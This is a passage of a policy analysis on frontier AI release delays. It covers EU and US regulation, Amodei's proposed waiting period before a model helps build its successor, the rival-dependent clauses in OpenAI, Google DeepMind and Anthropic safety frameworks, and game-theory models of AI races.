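GovAI tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%. It attributed nine others to factors such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or an unfinished product. Assuming all 375 releases could have gone to both markets, regulation was the main obstacle to about 7.5% of the 750 possible launches.

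The regulation was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months covered by the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI suggests this was because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied to language models. As with the high-risk standards, companies had a legal duty before they had clear instructions for meeting it.

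Delays varied widely around these averages. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, but software developers there could build on it as soon as American developers could. Delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026 there were none for publicly released models, although companies limited some specialised models to selected partners.

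Because the method uses the United States as its baseline, it would find no delay if a European rule led a company to postpone a release everywhere. Public explanations may also overstate the role of regulation, because a company whose product isn't ready may prefer to blame a regulator. And the count doesn't show whether the delays improved safety, since a company could use a delay to test its model further or just to wait for legal advice.

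### The US order and its 30 days

The US government began with cybersecurity risk. R&D World reported that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026 because it was good at finding software flaws, and that the model had flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws across about 50 of those partners. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity.

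The order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary system, a deadline that Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) calculates as 1 August. The agencies were to develop a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government would choose together.

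The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the period as 30 days and does not mention 90. R&D World describes the 30 days as "down from 90", but the 90-day period was only ever a proposal. It comes from a draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May and rejected hours beforehand, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

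The order does not explain the choice of 30 days, though its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The reported objections were to the draft as a whole. According to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Trump said he feared it would be too burdensome. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The White House had already invited leading AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Since the shorter period was the main change to the draft, it was probably a concession to these objections.

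thezvi defended the change on the ground that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. The 49-day gap between releases supports this, but it does not follow that a 90-day review would halve the number of releases. Reviews can overlap. A company that finishes a model every 49 days could still release one every 49 days, each of them 90 days later than before, and the government would have about two of its models under review at any time. The real costs are that each model reaches customers later, when it may already be out of date, and that the government needs enough staff to review several models at once.

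The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still take part. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so the US order's maximum is roughly equal to the 20 working days that the EU's code treats as a minimum for most serious risks. However, the US period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, so the government may have longer with it before the public does.

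Policy analyst Neil Chilson, quoted by thezvi, pointed out that the steps before and after the 30 days have no firm deadline. These are the government's decision on whether a model is covered and its advice on which partners may receive it. A developer can put the 30 days in its schedule but can't know when they will start or how soon afterwards it can proceed. Chilson worried that officials could use the lack of deadlines to favour some companies over others.

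Dean Ball, another policy analyst, asked what the intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer. He also objected to the secrecy. Most employees at AI companies have no security clearance, so if the threshold is classified, researchers may not know whether the model they are training is covered.

Lawyers and lobbyists disagreed more about the word "voluntary" than about the 30 days. The order bars the use of this part to create a licensing system, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that companies could come to feel obliged to accept its review periods and trusted partners. Developers that want government contracts already have a reason to take part. The government also has compulsory powers elsewhere, and the Commerce Department later ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding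 the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

### A legal wait before a model helps build its successor

The US order applies only to release, so a company could use a new model internally to build the next one before the government saw either. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period to cover this gap. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a frontier company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Safety work and smaller companies would be exempt. A "qualified agency" could extend the wait substantially.

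Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would also give people time to study each model before it helps build another.

These waits cannot overlap, as reviews before release can, because each model has to finish its wait before it can help build the next. Suppose building a new generation takes 120 days, and AI help later cuts this to 30. A company would go from three generations a year to 12 without a wait, but only from two to four with a 60-day wait before each. However fast the work became, the company could build at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, four with a 90-day wait, and 26 with Anthropic's own 14-day wait. These figures assume that work on the next model stops during the wait. In practice, staff would continue that work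 using older models, so the limit would be looser.

If a wait is required only for models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could avoid it by releasing a series of small improvements, none of them significant by itself. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, but it would need a reliable way to measure capabilities.

Several critics think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the waiting periods "too fast" and said the industry could still come dangerously close to full self-improvement. Häggström objected that Anthropic would not adopt the longer wait unilaterally. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project made a more basic criticism of Amodei's wider plan,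 arguing that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so official approval could give false reassurance while companies carried on as before. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI instead.

Others distrust the people who would write or enforce the rules. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the essay, reports the objections of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He argued that the regulator would be a single point of failure, and that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let the biggest developers shut out newcomers. The exemption for smaller companies addresses part of this concern, but not for a newcomer that reaches the frontier. In an earlier essay, Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism when the government blocks a model. An agency that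 could lengthen the wait would need similar limits.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. In a post on 30 November, he wrote that the company had supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams describes the bill as an industry draft that would override some state laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models, except when they pose imminent catastrophic harm.

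The proposal is still an outline, and Trump opposes binding AI rules. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if all of them voted for such a law, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

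### What regulators assumed about speed and cooperation

European legislators expected the standards bodies to finish before the duties began. The standards bodies were late, for reasons unrelated to how fast AI developers were moving.

Legislators also assumed that a law could keep pace with AI even if its duties began a year or more after it passed. A leading laboratory that releases a model every 49 days would release seven or eight in the year between the signing of the RAISE Act and its start date. The lag was longer for the AI Act. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one during the negotiations. In June 2026, Amodei judged in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the first serious policy steps were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

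Amodei also argued that early laws might have imposed pointless work and missed the main risks, because nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He therefore supported transparency laws first. This is a reasonable defence of the early laws' modest content, but it does not explain why developers needed a year or more to prepare. Companies that already publish safety frameworks should need less time to meet a reporting duty than a manufacturer needs to redesign a medical device.

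Companies have cooperated to varying degrees. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Microsoft and Anthropic welcomed the US order, but a public welcome is easy to give, and because the test is classified, it is hard for outsiders to learn which models the government has reviewed or for how long. GovAI's figures, at least up to May 2026, give little support to the fear that companies would abandon strictly regulated markets. Most models reached Europe at the same time as the United States, and the share was rising even as the AI Act's first duties took effect.

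## What developers assume about rivals and governments

A company that delays a model to work on safety bears most of the cost itself and may lose customers to a rival that does not delay. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all account for this by letting other developers' behaviour affect how much protection the company's own models need or how long they are delayed.

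### OpenAI's clause

In the public summary of its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full text also covers a rival that develops such a system without releasing it. The system must have reached the High or Critical level in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

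OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then lower its safeguards in that area, but only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to that from existing models. If a rival's dangerous model is available without safeguards, an attacker can use it, so strict safeguards on a second model prevent less harm. The argument is weaker if the second model is more capable or easier to use, or if the rival might still fix or withdraw its model.

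The clause does not specify who decides, so the framework's usual process presumably applies, in which the company's leadership makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group can also take rivals into account without using the clause. OpenAI has the group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about their safeguards, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary approval, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to announce that.

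Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. To see one way the clause could go wrong, suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and three careful companies with similar clauses all score 8. If a newcomer releases a comparable model with a score of 2, each of the three could drop to 3 and still be more protective than it. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company applies it to its own decision, and three small increases in risk may add up to a large one.

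The clause appears to remain in force. In May 2026, OpenAI said in a separate document on its legal duties that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with other models

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company compare its model with others whenever it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and has no separate clause for rivals. If the danger is misuse, and publicly available models are similarly capable but "have few mitigations", the company considers the risk added by its own release probably low. It can also accept a model's security as adequate if it matches that of similar models elsewhere.

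This is looser than OpenAI's clause in two ways. Google DeepMind doesn't have to announce that a comparison affected its decision, and its security need only equal a rival's. An "appropriate governance function" approves the release, but the framework does not name the people or committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

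The framework recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability but calls these recommendations "of limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them. This makes sense for theft, because a thief can steal a powerful model from whichever company guards it least. The same reasoning also gives every company a reason to wait for the others. The strictest recommendation is for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, and the company emphasises that the whole field must adopt it.

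When Google DeepMind tests how well a model can do AI research, it also assumes that no other group will put significantly more effort into this research than it does. It may therefore use its own progress as evidence of what the model can do. If the assumption is wrong, someone else who obtained the model could get more out of it than Google DeepMind's experience suggested.

### How Anthropic came to drop its pause pledge

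Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The protections came in sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and planned to fill in the details later.

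The pledge rested on several expectations, which Anthropic (2026) set out when it announced the new policy that February. It had hoped the earlier policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards on time, and that rivals would copy it. When a model reached a dangerous level, Anthropic planned to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also expected that governments would be helping to provide the most demanding safeguards by the time they were needed.

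Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within about eight months, and California, New York and the European Union began to require such frameworks. Anthropic built classifiers to detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

The expected evidence did not arrive. Anthropic's models began passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests were too limited to show that the risk was high. The company supported a trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

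Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped and shifted their attention towards competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation, which had reported that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

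These failures were connected. The lack of clear evidence of danger weakened Anthropic's case for government action, and Anthropic could not reach the strongest security without government help.

Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. It instead separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

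### The argument over the pledge

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

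He did not think such a pause would help unless other developers also slowed down. It might have been worthwhile if it had alarmed the rest of the world into acting, but he expected people to see it as a false alarm because the evidence was so ambiguous. He also wrote that the old policy had put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. Any strict condition carries this risk, because the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold know how saying yes would harm their employer.

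Karnofsky also said the pledge had never been unconditional. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if other developers didn't follow similar commitments. METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies, which he helped develop, also suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue if rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

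Anthropic has kept part of that duty by promising to say in its Risk Reports when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models make the added risk small. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic proceeds on the argument that its model adds little, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

Critics of the rewrite replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the pledge to them as binding, and that some people had based career decisions on it. They had expected the company to adjust the details as it learned more, but regarded the pause itself as the purpose of the policy. Karnofsky accepted that the policy had given people this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Other critics objected to treating the political climate as something Anthropic could only adapt to,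 since its leaders' public statements help shape that climate.

An earlier revision gives some support to both sides. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirement, according to the change log in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model's weights. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. Karnofsky wrote that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available.

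A critic would say the condition was relaxed just as it came due, but Karnofsky would see this as an example of how a rule written years in advance can require the wrong work. He worried that the old policy had drawn attention to the theft of weights at the expense of many small, unglamorous security improvements.

The critics are right that the pledge offered less protection than it seemed to, because Anthropic could remove it without anyone else's permission. Karnofsky makes a good case that the company could not have met the higher requirements in two years. But that alone does not justify dropping the pledge, because the policy prescribed a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The justification also depends on his claim that a pause by one company would do more harm than good, which nobody has tested. The old condition delayed one model by less than a week, and Anthropic removed the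 pledge before it could require a delay of months.

### The new condition

The 2026 policy still requires Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, set out in an appendix. If the company has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The policy does not specify how many weeks or months count as significant.

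Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then raise its own protections to their level. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could add at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

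The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions on risk assessments and the resulting plans. If the argument for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the Risk Report.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
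| What matters about rivals | One has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Similar models have weak or equal protections | None is close behind, or all have strong protections |
| Effect | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards | Google DeepMind may judge its own risk acceptable | Anthropic must delay until its protections are good enough |
| Who decides | Leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust |
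| Public notice | Required | No specific notice of the comparison | Risk Report, possibly redacted |

OpenAI starts with a requirement and relaxes it if a rival is careless. Anthropic's appendix starts with no duty to delay and creates one only if rivals are far behind or careful. It therefore requires no delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation that worried Anthropic most.

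After readers asked about this gap, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. By July, under the policy, the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This wording expresses willingness to pause but does not commit the company to it, though Anthropic later delayed its next model's training by at least six weeks when the appendix did not require it to.

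The appendix's duties to delay also depend on how it defines "highly capable". In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The April revision specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity. In July, Anthropic added that a model would not qualify if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

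Suppose AI research is becoming harder and would run at half its usual speed without AI help. If AI tools keep it at the usual speed, they have doubled the pace of research, but the model does not meet the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it is concerned about acceleration, whereas a steady trend may simply continue. The duty to delay may therefore begin later than a reader of the February version would have expected. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed within a year, which suggests that the threshold could matter soon, although METR used a different starting point.

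### How long a lead is

Amodei estimates that the gaps between leading American developers are rarely more than a few months, and that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. These figures depend heavily on which models and dates the comparison uses.

In a hypothetical case, a company finishes a model in January, gives it to selected partners in April and releases it to the public in July. A rival releases an equally capable model in September. The first company's lead is eight months counted from when it finished the model, five from the partner release and two from the public release. The rival may also have finished its own model months before September, in which case eight months overstates the lead.

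When researchers compare models by test scores, the gap in months depends on how fast scores are rising. If one model is ten points behind another and the best score rises by 20 points a year, the gap is six months. If progress speeds up to 40 points a year, the same ten points amount to only three months. A lead in months can therefore shrink even if the rival gets no closer in ability. The gap also varies with the test, since a model can match the leader on short questions while remaining well behind on long tasks.

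Estimates of the lag for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are different from estimates of the Chinese lag. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but a Chinese company may keep its best model closed, and companies elsewhere publish weights too. The Chinese lag is relevant to national competition, while the open-weight lag is a rough estimate of how long a dangerous ability will remain behind a company's safeguards, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A government preparing defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks should plan around the open-weight lag, even if the Chinese lag is longer.

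### An invented lead of 12 weeks

Suppose a developer believes it is 12 weeks ahead of its closest rival and decides to spend six of those weeks on safety work. The rival continues at its usual speed. The table shows where the developer stands afterwards if its true lead was four, 12 or 20 weeks.

| True lead at the start | Position if all capabilities work stops | Position if half of it continues |
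|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks behind | 1 week ahead |
| 12 weeks | 6 weeks ahead | 9 weeks ahead |
| 20 weeks | 14 weeks ahead | 17 weeks ahead |

If the three leads are equally likely, the developer will on average be six weeks ahead after a full stop, as it planned, but it has a one-in-three chance of falling behind. Letting half the work continue removes that risk in this example, because six weeks of safety work then delays progress by only three weeks. Lifland found that Anthropic's training delay would set progress back by only days, which suggests that a real delay can set a developer back even less.

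Underestimating the lead also reduces safety. A developer with a policy like Anthropic's might consider any lead over eight weeks significant. If it believes it is 12 weeks ahead, it stops all capabilities work for four weeks and then resumes. If it was really 20 weeks ahead, it could have paused for 12 weeks and spent the extra eight on safety work. Nobody would notice this error, but everyone would notice if a rival overtook the developer, so a company that learns mainly from visible mistakes will tend to assume that its lead is short.

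If a company selling a chatbot falls two weeks behind a rival, it may lose some customers and win them back with its next release. Being two weeks behind might matter far more if the first company to automate AI research could keep widening its lead.

### The lead Anthropic gave up with Mythos

Anthropic accepted a commercial cost when it limited Mythos to selected partners in April 2026. The company says it later extended Project Glasswing, the programme through which partners use the model, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

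Limiting a release is a commercial sacrifice. The company loses sales, but it can still use the model internally and shows rivals less of what the model can do. The Mythos decision is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will forgo revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence that it would let a rival build a more capable model first. thezvi thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

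thezvi also questions whether Anthropic needs a lead at all. The company's strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and put pressure on others to adopt them. Amodei gives recruitment as an example. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he accepts that a company can set this kind of example from second or joint first place. If so, falling slightly behind would cost Anthropic less influence than its case for dropping the pledge implies. thezvi adds that by competing at the frontier Anthropic also encourages others to speed up.

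Anthropic could reply that a company far behind would have no frontier models on which to study the newest risks. That is a reason to stay close to the front, which allows a larger delay than needing to be first.

### Deciding without knowing what rivals are doing

All these policies require a company to know things about its competitors that they often keep secret. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". As an example, it cited its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which it said had come "at a real competitive cost".

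This admission makes OpenAI's own clause harder to use. The company promised to confirm rigorously that a rival lacked comparable safeguards before lowering its own. It can test a rival's public product, but the clause also covers unreleased models, and OpenAI cannot easily inspect the security around a model that a rival uses only internally. If OpenAI keeps to the wording, it should leave its safeguards in place when it is uncertain.

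Uncertainty about competitors weakens Anthropic's duties. Its appendix makes them depend on "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, or "strong evidence" that all competitors are careful, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. Suppose it has four relevant competitors and a 70% chance of getting clear evidence about each, independently of the others. The chance of getting it about all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. So even if Anthropic had a long lead, it would be required to use it for safety only about a quarter of the time. The company says it will use its best judgement when it cannot tell, but the people judging have a commercial reason to doubt that they are ahead.

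A shared source of information would help with both problems. Outside evaluators with access to several companies could report whether each met a common standard, without revealing how its models work. OpenAI's published perplexity scores cover its progress but not its safeguards. The company argued that without shared standards, developers who take more care would be at a disadvantage.

### What governments do to the plan

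Anthropic's original policy assumed that governments would become more willing to act as AI became more dangerous. A common objection to such action in the United States is that slowing down would let China win the AI race. OpenAI wants shared limits but acknowledges that countries see the most capable systems as vital to their security and competitiveness.

The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay and of the national lead. If every American developer stopped for six weeks, their relative positions would not change, but the country would lose about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. If Amodei's proposed 90-day wait stopped all American progress twice a year while Chinese developers continued at the old American pace, a six-month lead would last one year and a 12-month lead two. This is a worst case, because research would continue with older models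 during the wait, and Chinese developers might also slow down if they rely partly on copying American advances. The objection is a reason to seek an agreement with China before adopting long waits, but a weak argument against a single six-week delay.

Governments can also interrupt a company's plans directly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days in June 2026. The likely cause was a Commerce Department order, reported by CFR, requiring Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Under such an order, a company that cannot check each user's nationality may have to close a model to everyone until it can, and it may also have to restrict its own foreign employees' access.

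Developers had little reason to plan for a suspension after release. The voluntary review in the June executive order came before release, so a company could reasonably have allowed a month for it and no time for delays afterwards. The scenarios in Anthropic's appendix all concern competitors, so they did not cover a suspension either. The suspension lasted eighteen days, more than a third of the 49-day median gap between a leading laboratory's releases in early 2026. A company whose next safety tests depended on data from the suspended model would have had to delay the tests or do without the data.

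## What formal models of a race say about timing and safety

The rival clauses in developers' policies are based on the assumption that a company that slows down for safety may lose its place to one that doesn't. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when this pressure leads companies to cut safety work. The models use arbitrary units, so their numbers illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts.

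### Racing to the Precipice

Several later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

Only the winner's system matters. It works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

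Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − *g*. It therefore compares two payoffs:

- If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*).
- If it undercuts the leader, it gets about *s* − *g*.

Undercutting is worthwhile when *s* − *g* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *g*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *g*/*e*, or 1 if *g*/*e* is more than 1. With a higher level it would lose the race, and with a lower one it would take an unnecessary risk. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for teams with public capabilities.

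*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the second team's choice, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. When *g* is less than *e*, this choice makes the two teams' scores equal. The second team never wins, but the leader would lose to it by taking more care.

With a gap of 0.4 and enmity *e* = 1, the leader chooses *s* = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader raises *s* to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. At an enmity of 0.4 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

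The paper assumes both teams know the gap exactly. As an extension of the model, suppose *e* = 1 and the leader wrongly believes that its lead of 0.4 is only 0.1. It chooses *s* = 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The leader gained nothing from the extra risk, because it would have won at *s* = 0.4 too.

Overestimating the lead is also dangerous, because the leader may then lose to a less careful rival. If the leader believes the gap is 0.6, it chooses *s* = 0.6. A rival that knows the true gap can then win with a safety level just under 0.2, so the chance of disaster is about 80%.

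### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. They draw each team's capability at random from 0 to a maximum *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again up to a limit of 1, so more teams or more enmity mean less safety.

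The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, with *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 4 | Five teams, *µ* = 4 | Two teams, *µ* = 10 | Five teams, *µ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

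More information also increases the danger in this table. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, which happens more often than every team being weak. But more information can reduce the danger when enmity is lower. For two teams with *e* and *µ* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

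Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the effect of information also depends on luck. In the original model the highest score always wins, but in theirs it only improves the odds. A team whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. If *d* is 0.1, the team with the higher score wins 62% of the time at *m* = 5 and 73% of the time at *m* = 10.

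At low values of *m*, luck matters more, so cutting corners gains a team little and the race is usually safer. In one simulation, public information made the race safer when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. Public information discourages weak teams that can see they have little chance, but it also shows close rivals how close they are. The second effect is stronger when an advantage is decisive.

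Emery-Xu and colleagues, writing about races between countries, suggest that a race becomes more decisive as it nears its end and researchers learn what works. They warn that exaggerated claims of fast, certain progress could lead governments to give up safety for an advantage that doesn't exist.

The American build-up of long-range missiles after 1957 is a historical example of a government speeding up because it overestimated a rival. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but by 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These counts don't measure how much safety the United States gave up by speeding up.

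The original model may also overestimate safety because it includes only the winner's. If both sides' systems could cause a disaster, each side bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. When nobody knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both sides contribute equally to the risk, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives a safety level 45% lower than the original model does, unless the limit of 1 applies.

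### When rivals would stop together

In those models, each team chooses its safety level once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two firms that can respond to each other. Both advance at the same speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has gone, and it ends once both have stopped. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but if they stop in time, they can keep earning from the technology they have already built.

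A firm gains from advancing as long as its profits grow by a larger percentage than the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time. Rivalry adds to profit growth because a firm that pulls ahead also takes customers from its competitor.

In one of the paper's examples, profits grow at a rate of 0.3 from better technology alone, and rivalry adds 0.5 when the firms are level. The hazard at time *t* is 0.2 × exp(0.4*t*). Without rivalry, the firms would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, at about time 1.0. With rivalry, they may continue until it reaches 0.8, at about time 3.5.

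The firms go no further if each can see immediately when the other stops. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If the rival finds out too slowly, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. Both firms may then race forever, which makes disaster certain.

*Racing to Ruin* also considers firms that fear their rival will never stop. In another example, the hazard is 1, so disaster comes after one unit of time on average. If it takes two units on average to notice that a rival has stopped, the paper's formulas imply that a firm should be willing to stop first when it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival is rational and will follow. If both firms put that chance below about 9%, they race until disaster. Between these levels, they may race on or stop together.

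These thresholds are low because the danger is great. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, a firm would stop first only if the chance were at least 38%. Cooperation is therefore harder when the danger is moderate.

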